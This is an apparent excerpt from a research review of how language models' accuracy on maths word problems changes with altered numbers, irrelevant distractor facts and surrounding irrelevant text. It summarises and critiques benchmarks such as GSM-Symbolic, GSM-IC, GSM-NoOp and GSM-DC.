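Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. The average score fell by 5.3 points, close to the 5.9-point drop that the original study reported for the same models. Scores for individual models differed more between the two studies. Gemma 2 2B, for example, solved 46% of the original questions in the first study and 24% in the second. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the publicly available versions of some models had changed, or that small differences in the prompts affected the scores.

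Tested individually, eight of the 20 changes were statistically significant. But 20 tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average if nothing had changed, so the researchers also applied a correction for multiple tests. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop from 60% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants remained significant.

The other models may still have been affected. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, which was not significant, while Phi-3.5 mini lost 7.6 points, which was significant before the correction. For Gemma 2 27B, the largest model, the 95% confidence interval runs from an 86% cut in the odds of a right answer to an 81% increase, so the effect could be zero or very large. Generating more variants would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 original questions.

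The re-evaluation also confirmed that the variants had larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared all the integers written in digits in the two sets of questions and found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so for some number *n*, the share of integers no larger than *n* was 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had instead counted the digits in answers. They found somewhat more three-digit answers in the variants but judged that the range "does not increase significantly".

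In four of the eight models with a significant change, larger numbers predicted lower accuracy. When the researchers controlled for number size, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in four models, including three of those where larger numbers predicted lower accuracy. This suggests that number size explains some of the fall, though the loss of significance alone doesn't prove it.

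Długosz and colleagues then had the eight models write a short Python program for each question and ran the programs to get the answers. Number size no longer had a significant effect on any of the models.

### Different models failed in different ways

The researchers tested the eight models with four new prompts. One reworded the solved examples in plain language. Another divided each example into what is given, what to find and the solution. The last two asked for code, one in a simple form and the other divided in the same way. For five of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was not significant with any of the new prompts.

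This table gives the change in accuracy from originals to variants, in percentage points, for the five models that Długosz and colleagues discuss in most detail:

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
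| Mathstral 7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

They concluded that Phi-2's main problem was arithmetic. It had trouble with the variants under all three prompts that made it calculate, but not when the computer did the calculating.

A structured prompt removed the gap between Gemma 2B's accuracy on the originals and on the variants, so they think the model had struggled to keep track of which number belonged to which thing. The scores make this doubtful. Switching from the reworded prompt to the structured one raised accuracy on the variants only from 10.9% to 14.5% and lowered accuracy on the originals from 21% to 12%, so most of the gap closed because the model did worse on the originals.

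For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained specially for maths, number size explained little or nothing. The researchers could find no explanation except that these models were repeating patterns from their training data. But the gaps under the reworded prompt (5.5 and 4.3 points), though not statistically significant, are not much smaller than those under the original prompt, so the data don't show whether rewording made a real difference.

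Llama 3 8B seemed to have trouble solving a problem while following an unfamiliar format. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded prompt and to 16% with the structured one, and many of its answers were empty.

Długosz and colleagues present all these explanations as hypotheses. They observed only what the models wrote, and would need to examine the models' internal computations to confirm the causes.

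### Memorised questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the fall, meaning that some GSM8K test questions were in the training data. A model that has memorized the answer 14 to the question about Sophie's toys will still be right if only Sophie's name changes, but wrong if the numbers change. Contamination would therefore produce the pattern the researchers found, in which changing names had little effect and changing numbers had more. Harder arithmetic would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from comparing the two kinds of change which explanation is responsible.

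Phi-2's results show how hard it is to separate contamination from weak arithmetic. When it wrote simple code instead of calculating, its score on the originals barely changed, from 60% to 63%, but its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%. So it could usually find the right method for the variants, and most of the gap between originals and variants seems to have come from calculation. But doing the calculations itself lowered its score by 27 points on the variants and only three on the originals, which is strange because the numbers in the variants were only somewhat larger. Phi-2 may have seen the original solutions in training and memorized the results of their sums, which would also be contamination, even though it looks like a problem with arithmetic.

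The obvious remedy is to change the numbers without making them longer. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a benchmark in Bangla, has one type of change that replaces each number with another of the same length and a separate type that adds digits, for example by turning 2 into 200. But even a same-length replacement can make a question harder. In one of its examples, taken from GSM8K, a shirt takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white. If the 2 becomes a 3, the shirt needs one and a half bolts of white, so the solver has to deal with a fraction. If accuracy still fell when the new numbers were as short and as easy to work with as the originals, contamination would be a much more likely cause.

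### How much of the original claim remains

The average drop of about five points in small models is probably real, at least for these 100 questions. Two separate runs gave similar averages, and almost every model's score fell in the second. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same original questions. If the original numbers happened to be easy, every model would have lost accuracy on the variants.

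Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning", which goes well beyond this. Miscalculation and memorised questions could both lower accuracy on the variants, and neither shows how a model solves the questions it gets right. The results of the best models of the time also gave little support for a general limit. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, o1-mini gained 1.5, and o1-preview lost 3.3, though o1-preview's score on the original questions was only certain to within about four points. The falls on GSM-NoOp were much larger and remained significant when Ivanova and colleagues tested them, but they came from adding irrelevant clauses rather than changing the numbers.

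Concluding that models don't rely on matching questions to familiar types would also go too far, since that approach could handle new numbers perfectly well as long as the type of question stayed the same.

### Newer models

Długosz and colleagues tested only open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They used the same models as the original study, though these were old, so that they could compare results. They warn that their findings may not apply to the strongest models. There is little evidence on how changing the numbers affects the leading models of 2026, but two studies from that year used the same material.

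*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 questions. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording, but did much worse on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to decline to answer.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) uses the GSM-Symbolic variants to compare ways of prompting a model. Code helped the small models of 2024 because they were bad at arithmetic, but this model's arithmetic was reliable when it simply wrote out its working, so code no longer had an advantage. The method in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it was the least robust to the new names and numbers. A computer will run a program as written even if the model has misread the question, whereas a model reasoning in words may detect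 the error.

The original design would also have too few questions to test a leading model. If a model scores 97% on 100 original questions, that score has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a two-point fall on the variants could not be distinguished from chance. Turning all 1,319 GSM8K test questions into templates would reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points.

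## Irrelevant details inside the question

An irrelevant fact doesn't make a question's arithmetic harder, so a model that gets the question wrong only when the fact is added has probably misjudged what matters. Models from 2022 to 2024 made many such mistakes. The strongest newer models seem to make few when the fact is clearly irrelevant, but the evidence is thin, partly because people and models don't always agree on which facts are clearly irrelevant.

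### One added sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, introduced a benchmark called GSM-IC. They took 100 GSM8K questions that at least one of their prompts could solve and added a sentence just before the final question. In one problem, Jeanne has five tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost five, four and four tickets, so she needs eight more. The researchers varied the added sentence in three ways:

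- Topic: it could be close to the story, such as a remark about riding to the bus station, or unrelated, such as someone's shoe size.
- Name: it could be about someone connected to a character, such as Jeanne's neighbour, or a stranger called Ada.
- Number: it could contain a number within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution, or a number far outside that range.

Combining these choices gave 58,052 questions. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged, then tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on a sample of 4,000, or about 40 versions of each base question. Their prompting methods included chain of thought and least-to-most, in which the model first breaks the question into smaller ones.

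| Model and prompt | Base questions | With a distractor | Solved with every distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 80% | 68.4% | 9% |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 81% | 76.3% | 5% |

At best, a model solved 18% of the base questions under every type of distractor. This figure sounds worse than it is, because a solver who got each of a question's 40 or so versions right 96% of the time, with independent mistakes, would score about the same. The fall in average accuracy is better evidence that the distractors hurt performance.

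Even that fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose questions that the models had already solved. The chain-of-thought prompt solved 95% of them but only 60% of a larger set of GSM8K questions. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky, and any change to the wording might have made them wrong. The researchers could have found out how many by adding a harmless sentence without a number to each question.

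The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. With a chain of thought, code-davinci-002 was 63.1% accurate when the sentence was close to the story's topic and 80.7% accurate when it was unrelated. Naming someone connected to a character in the story, rather than a stranger, lowered accuracy by about eight points. Using a number close in size to those in the story, rather than a very different one, lowered it by about four.

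The models often used the irrelevant number in their calculations, but a distractor could also cause errors when they didn't. In one question, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. An added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With the least-to-most prompt, the model's solution had Maria buying soap every ten months and gave an answer of $960. With a chain of thought, the model never used the ten, but it left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and answered $96.

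Shi and colleagues found that simple remedies made code-davinci-002 more accurate. With chain-of-thought prompting, its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8% when they told it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, and to 76.8% when they instead gave it a solved example that contained a distractor. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised accuracy to 88.1%, and to 93.4% with the least-to-most prompt. Even with the distractors, at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the questions.

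### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) describes GSM-NoOp, a dataset whose distractors are harder to dismiss. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

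GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.0% on GSM-NoOp, and Phi-3 mini's fell by more than 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For instance, they noticed that models often multiplied when a statement mentioned a discount, regardless of the context.

The researchers also tested whether solved examples would help. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the distractor, so the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. In another, it contained eight different questions with distractors, each solved by ignoring the distractor. Neither kind of example restored the performance of the main models. With the second kind, Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A few models that were weaker on ordinary questions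 did much better with the first kind, which the researchers found notable but did not explain.

### A replication in 2026

These results are for models that are now about two years old. In March 2026, a replication retested GPT-4o, using the August 2024 version, and also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replicators made their own.

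The replicators started with 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, ten from each of the 100 templates. For each question, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant but plausible statement containing a number, using the three published GSM-NoOp examples as a guide. The replicators then removed malformed items, leaving 945. As in the original study, they put eight solved examples in the prompt and took the last number in the response as the answer.

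They then had GPT-5.5 label each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It judged only 117 of the 945, or 12.4%, to be truly irrelevant. Here are some of its decisions:

| Added fact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop gives 15% off purchases of 50 or more anchors | Kept | The customer buys fewer than 50 |
| Luis took three unpaid days off in February | Kept | The question is about a later total |
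| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | Kept | It changes no count |
| Three of Qasim's baskets turned out to be 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers | Rejected | It may change his points total |
| The items were on sale for €12 each last month | Rejected | There are now two prices, and either might apply |
| The same bags held 8 kg each last season | Rejected | There are now two weights for the same bags |

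On all 945 questions, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. On the 117 that passed the audit, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus also audited the distractors and kept about 36% of them. On that larger set, the drops were again indistinguishable from zero.

The replicators concluded that models were making a sensible guess that the added facts mattered. This is plausible for their own questions but less certain for Apple's, because nobody outside the original team can check how many of Apple's questions were ambiguous. The similar falls in performance suggest that the two sets were alike, but the falls could also have had different causes.

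### Weaknesses of the audit

The two auditors agreed poorly, with a κ of 0.32, where 0 means they agree only as often as chance and 1 means they always agree. Much of the disagreement probably arose because one auditor was stricter than the other. If κ compares decisions to keep or reject, two judges who keep 12% and 36% can't score above about 0.4. A κ of 0.32 would then mean that Claude kept nearly nine in ten of the distractors that GPT-5.5 kept, and also kept about a quarter of the whole set that GPT-5.5 rejected.

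Some of the rejected distractors may have been fair. Luis's days off and last month's sale are both facts about the past, but GPT-5.5 kept one and rejected the other. If a question gives today's price and asks what someone pays today, last month's price is more tempting to use than days off in February, but no more relevant. If an auditor rejects tempting facts, the remaining set will be easy, and a model could do well on it while still failing on harder distractors that a careful person would ignore.

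The larger set that passed Claude's audit partly addresses this worry, since it included many distractors that GPT-5.5 had rejected. But Claude Opus also wrote the distractors and was one of the models tested. A model that labels a fact irrelevant when asked will probably also ignore it when solving the problem, so Claude's audit may have selected questions that suited Claude. GPT-4o's results on that set are more informative, because it neither wrote nor audited the distractors.

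The smaller set also has too few questions to rule out a modest fall in accuracy. If a model solved all 117 questions without the distractors and got two wrong with them, its accuracy would fall by 1.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the true fall would run from 0.2 to 6 points. Even if it got none wrong, a true fall of 3 points would still be possible. The actual uncertainty is somewhat greater because some questions come from the same template.

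Answers from careful people would help to settle which distractors were fair, though collecting them would cost more.

### Was the fact stated for a reason?

People normally mention a fact because they think it matters. The philosopher Paul Grice treated relevance as one of the basic rules of conversation, and listeners routinely rely on it. School problems strengthen this expectation, since almost every number in them is meant to be used. A model may subtract the small kiwis because the details mentioned in a question are usually relevant.

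This objection works well for Qasim's baskets. If three of his 3-pointers were really 2-pointers, he has three fewer points, and someone who asks for his total presumably wants the corrected one. A model that gives the original answer has therefore arguably made the mistake, and GPT-5.5 was right to reject this distractor.

Assuming that every detail was mentioned for a reason does not excuse a mistake on the anchors. A reader who assumes this about the discount will check whether it applies, see that the customer is buying fewer than 50, and charge the full price. The discount has a purpose in the story but doesn't change the answer, and a model that takes 15% off has ignored the condition.

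The kiwi question falls somewhere in between. Small kiwis are still kiwis, and the question asks how many Oliver has, so 190 is the better answer. However, the word "but" suggests an exception, and a reader might wonder whether the small ones were thrown away. The question would be a fairer test without that word. Yang, Li and colleagues use a language model to write distractors, and they tell it to avoid "but", "however" and "though".

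There is also evidence that the models of the time had a deeper problem than expecting every fact to matter. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved examples with irrelevant facts should have corrected that expectation, but it made no difference. In GSM-IC, telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Many of the distractors in GSM-IC, such as a neighbour's shoe size in a question about fairground tickets, have no sensible use in the problem.

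A tester can look at the wrong answers to see which explanation fits. Someone who left out the small kiwis would get 185, while no reasonable reading would give 200. If a model also says that it is leaving out the small kiwis, a user can at least see the assumption and correct it.

### Adding distractors in measured amounts

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this ambiguity by building questions from graphs. In their benchmark, GSM-DC, each point in the graph is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program picks a path of dependent quantities as the solution, then adds other quantities as distractors. Distractors can depend on quantities in the solution, but nothing in the solution depends on a distractor, so they can't affect the answer.

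In one question, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of Meat Markets. One irrelevant detail gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of three other quantities, including the number of Meat Markets. To avoid errors with large numbers, the benchmark keeps only the remainder after dividing by five, so the answer is 1 instead of 16.

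The researchers tested six models on questions that had 1 to 15 distractors and took two to five steps to solve, with 100 questions for each combination. On five-step questions, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Distractors lowered scores more when the solution had more steps.

A response counted as correct in these scores only if it got every intermediate step right, included every necessary quantity and mentioned no unnecessary one. A person who worked out the number of Seafood Supermarkets, realized that it wasn't needed and then gave the right answer would fail. The proportion of correct final answers also fell as distractors increased, but it stayed relatively high, so GPT-4.1's score of 2% doesn't mean that it got 98% of the answers wrong.

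Yang, Huang and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the error rate is proportional to the number of distractors raised to some power. For Grok-3-Beta, the power was 0.11 on two-step questions and 0.49 on five-step ones. At a power of 0.49, the error rate would nearly quadruple between one distractor and 15, but the scores above imply a rise from 57% to 81%. The formula doesn't fit those scores, so the evidence that distractors do more harm on longer problems is better than the evidence for any exact law.

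More distractors make a question longer, and GSM-DC has no version with harmless text of the same length, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from length alone. The questions are also so unlike ordinary word problems that the results may be a poor guide to how often a single stray fact would mislead a model.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have more room to notice that a fact is irrelevant, but small ones can still lose a good deal of accuracy. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, added distractors to 1,250 word problems in Bangla from two existing benchmarks, MGSM and MSVAMP. They made three versions of each problem:

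- One adds a quantity of the same kind that belongs to someone or something else.
- One adds another property of an object already in the story, such as its weight when the question is about its price.
- One adds an event with no effect, such as a purchase that someone planned but never made.

Here are some of their results:

| Model | MGSM, original | MGSM, with distractors | MSVAMP, original | MSVAMP, with distractors |
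|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4% | 13.7% | 53.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% | 54.3% | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | 82.8% | 62.9% | 78.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 88.0% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 66.9% |

The two reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points while using about five times as many tokens as the standard models. Quantities that belonged to someone else were the most harmful kind of distractor. The models also wrote much more when problems contained distractors. On MGSM, Qwen 3 8B averaged 2,074 tokens on the original problems and 3,662 on the altered ones. The researchers capped responses at 7,168 tokens, so some failures may have come from reaching that limit.

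Some of the distractors may have been unfair. GPT-4.1 and one native Bangla speaker checked that the answers had not changed, and 3,685 of 3,750 problems (98%) passed. In the GSM-NoOp replication, the auditors passed 12% and 36%. The Bangla distractors may have been clearer, or the check may have been more lenient. Using a chain of thought, GPT-4.1 solved only about 64% of the problems it had approved. The only human reviewer could also have missed ambiguities.

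In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects on larger reasoning models. To imitate the untidy questions that real users write, they combined irrelevant facts with typing errors, stray symbols and sentences in the wrong order. They made 220 templates and tested each model on questions with no noise and with five increasing levels of it. At level 5, every question includes all the irrelevant statements written for its template, usually three to six.

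| Model | No noise | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 63.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 83.2% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 84.6% | 85.7% |

With about 440 test questions at each level, the changes for o3-mini and QwQ-32B could be due to chance. QwQ-32B also had an advantage, because the researchers reviewed and revised any template on which it scored below 80%. Changing questions that confused QwQ-32B would raise its score even if the questions had been fair.

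The main scores don't separate the harm caused by irrelevant facts from the harm caused by the other noise. But one example looks like the kiwi problem. A couple books a hotel for five nights at $324 a night with a 35% discount, so they pay $1,053. The question adds that the price includes a free breakfast worth $34 per person per day. The model wrongly subtracts the value of the breakfasts before applying the discount and gets $832.

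The different results for reasoning models could come from their size, the language or the distractors. The Qwen 3 models have 4 and 8 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B has 32 billion. Testing the same models on both sets of questions, in both languages, would help separate these explanations.

### What training improves

Training on distractors can make a model much better at ignoring similar ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 GSM-DC questions with up to 15 steps. They trained separate copies with different amounts of distraction and compared the strict step-by-step scores:

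| Distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Heavy | 82.3% | 78.0% |

Training with heavy distraction more than doubled the score on questions with distractors and did not lower the score on questions without them. Light distraction helped less and lowered the score on questions without distractors. The benefit was much smaller on problems longer than any in training. On questions with distractors and 16 to 22 steps, the copy of the model trained without distractors scored 13.2%, and the copy trained with heavy distraction scored 18.6%.

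Other studies also found gains, but smaller ones. Anantheswaran et al. (2025), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, found that irrelevant numbers reduced accuracy by about 26% in relative terms, and that training Qwen-2 and Mistral on such problems improved their performance by about 8%. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for picking out helpful information, and reports improvements with and without irrelevant material.

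The gains in *GSM-Noise* were larger, but they may not reflect greater robustness. Zhang, Huang and colleagues taught models to rewrite a question more clearly before solving it. After training that rewarded right answers, Llama 3.2 3B's score at level 5 rose from 12.5% to 48.4%. The model had scored only 23% on clean questions before training, so it must have become better at solving the problems in general, or at giving answers in the expected form. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the trained model still scored 41.4%. The training and test questions also seem to have come from the same 220 templates, which would have let the model learn the irrelevant statements.

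A model can also become more robust without seeing added distractors in training. Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to turn a problem into a list of quantities and operations, label each quantity as needed or irrelevant, and leave the calculation to a program. Their training problems had 0.21 distractors on average, compared with 2.7 in the altered test problems. When distractors were added, the trained 12B model lost 12 to 14 points, while the ordinary version with a chain of thought lost 23 to 24. The trained model used about a ninth as many tokens as the reasoning models. An earlier version of it scored 65.4% on the altered MSVAMP problems with the labels and 60.4% without them.

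### Why a published distractor becomes a weaker test

Training can teach a model to recognize a type of distractor without teaching it to judge relevance. The GSM-IC distractors came from a limited set of templates, and a remark about shoe size was irrelevant every time it appeared. Another dataset, GSM-8K-Adv, adds a pet shop's humidity to a question about how many cats the shop has left. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that such questions stop being difficult once students or models learn that sentences about humidity are always irrelevant. A model that has learned this has learned what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut.

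Some distractors are also easier than others from the start. Llama 2 7B lost about 22 points on Yang, Li and colleagues' questions but only 5.75 on GSM-8K-Adv. The model is older than GSM-8K-Adv, so it can't have learned to ignore that dataset's distractors in training. Yang, Li and colleagues' system is designed to keep each distractor close to the story. For example, it adds the number of slices in a medium pizza to a question about large and small pizzas. The larger fall may mean that these distractors were harder, or that more of them were faulty.

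Keeping some distractors private helps, but a model may still have learned the general type of distractor from similar published questions. A tester can check for this by using the same fact in two questions, one where it is irrelevant and one where it is needed. In the library problem, nine of the 27 new books have blue covers. This fact is irrelevant to how many books remain in the library, but it is needed to work out how many of the new books are not blue. The answer to the second question is 18, and a model that has only learned to skip remarks about colour will get it wrong.

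## Irrelevant text around the question

When irrelevant text comes before or after a complete question, it is harder to argue that a model was right to use it, because the text is plainly separate from the question. A scene from Shakespeare is clearly not needed to solve the equation below it, whereas a reader might wonder whether the small kiwis in a word problem matter.

This kind of text is also common in practice. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The pages it opens, the logs its programs print and its own earlier steps often stay in the prompt. When it reaches a small calculation, most of the prompt may be irrelevant.

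Meaningless text hardly changes the average accuracy of most strong models, but it changes their answers to some questions. Average accuracy can fall a lot when the problems require long reasoning or when the added text is misleading.

### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

Zhang and colleagues, who defined INS and WTD, built ten 10,000-token contexts from made-up words. They put each context in a separate message before the question. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from each of the others.

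The models had to give an answer with a brief explanation. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level, so the main results describe models that answer quickly. This table gives the range of results over the four benchmarks, in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted from INS and WTD:

| Model | Change in average accuracy | INS | WTD (worst 10%) |
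|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 1.4 to 4.9 | 4.3 to 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3 to 6.2 | 7.4 to 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0 to 5.6 | 5.4 to 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 1.2 to 6.9 | 4.2 to 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 to +0.6 | 2.5 to 6.6 | 15.6 to 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 2.7 to 11.3 | 12.2 to 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 to −0.2 | 0.8 to 3.6 | 3.3 to 15.3 |
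| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.0 to +8.5 | 3.1 to 13.6 | 10.6 to 34.4 |

The made-up words changed accuracy much more on some questions than on average. GPT-5.5's average accuracy never moved by more than 0.9 points, but on GPQA Diamond it lost about 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points on average on the same benchmark, but 53 points on its 19 worst-affected questions. Across models, the most improved tenth and the most harmed tenth of the questions accounted for 88.3% of all the change.

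The highest INS was 13.6, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA Diamond. The made-up words mostly helped the model here, for reasons that remain unclear. Its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Before the noise correction, its gains averaged about 12.5 points over all the questions and its losses about 4.

Chance does not explain the losses in the worst tenth. When Zhang and colleagues picked the worst questions using one set of answers and measured the fall using another, WTD came out slightly higher for almost every model and benchmark. It ranged from 5 to 16 points for GPT-5.5 and from 14 to 62 for Mistral Large 3. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for all eight models on all four benchmarks.

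GPT-5.4's answers to two questions show that the changes can be for better or worse. One question asked for 22 / 2 + 9 and offered ten options. Without the made-up words, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then worked through the sum and corrected itself to 20. With them, it chose 19 and wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Another asked which of ten "vowels" has no vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z without the made-up words, although Z is not a vowel, and correctly chose E with them.

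Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation mistakes or similar slips, compared with 37% of the errors that disappeared. On SimpleQA Verified, almost all the errors were false facts.

### Each model has its own fragile questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same questions are easy to disturb in different models by correlating the changes on each question for every pair of models. The average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, which means no relationship. The 50 worst-affected questions for each model, a tenth of the total, typically included about eight that were also among another model's worst 50, compared with about five expected by chance.

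Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, but they can't explain this result. The changes in one half of each model's answers predicted the changes in the other half well, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. With measurements this reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

The affected questions were not unusually ambiguous either. Three models judged whether each question was ambiguous or left out something necessary, and 42% of the questions were flagged by at least one of them. The flags predicted neither the direction nor the size of GPT-5.4's changes. For some of the GSM-NoOp distractors, the model's answer could be defended as a sensible guess about an unclear question, but that defence has little support here.

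A model's own uncertainty was a slightly better predictor. Irrelevant text tended to change GPT-5.4's results more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without any context. But the correlation was only 0.21, and uncertainty didn't predict whether the text would help or hurt. A tester therefore can't identify the questions on which irrelevant text will affect a model by reading them or by testing a different model.

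### Type of text, length and reasoning

Made-up words are unusual in prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. Every type of text produced instability on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified. The earlier conversation gave the highest INS on both, perhaps because it looked most like the task. Made-up words gave the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA Verified, so no type was always the most harmful.

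Different types of irrelevant text tended to change the answers to the same questions, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.37 between types on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA Verified. A model may keep its answer to a question when random web pages are added but change it when a page of chat is added.

Even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's WTD kept rising as the length increased to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also influenced which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes with 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. Testing with short text is therefore a poor way to find the questions that long text will affect.

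Zhang and colleagues reduced GPT-4.1's WTD by telling it to think step by step. It fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA Diamond and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA Verified. A model that does the sum before choosing an option is less likely to settle on 19, but working through a question helps less when the difficulty is remembering a fact.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning from none to low sharply improved its performance on MMLU-Pro and made it nearly as stable as GPT-5.5. Raising it further did not reliably help. At the high setting, calculation errors nearly disappeared, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

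Training may also affect stability. Zhang and colleagues compared two small open-weight models with versions their developers had trained further to follow instructions. This training raised WTD from 13.7 to 21.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's accuracy without context also rose by 20 points, which left more room for it to fall, but Qwen's rose by only 1.3.

### Irrelevant text can shorten the working

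If long working protects a model, anything that shortens the working could remove some of that protection. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that irrelevant text shortens the working of reasoning models. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level maths problems and labelled the plays "old data" so that the models would have no reason to use them.

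| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

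All five models wrote less and scored lower. The smallest drop, 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, could easily be chance. In a separate test with 50 attempts at each of 30 problems, Gemma and gpt-oss-120b lost points mainly on the medium and hard problems. The content of the text seemed to matter little. Qwen3.5 27B and gpt-oss-120b scored within a point of their Shakespeare results when the text was mathematical lemmas and their proofs instead.

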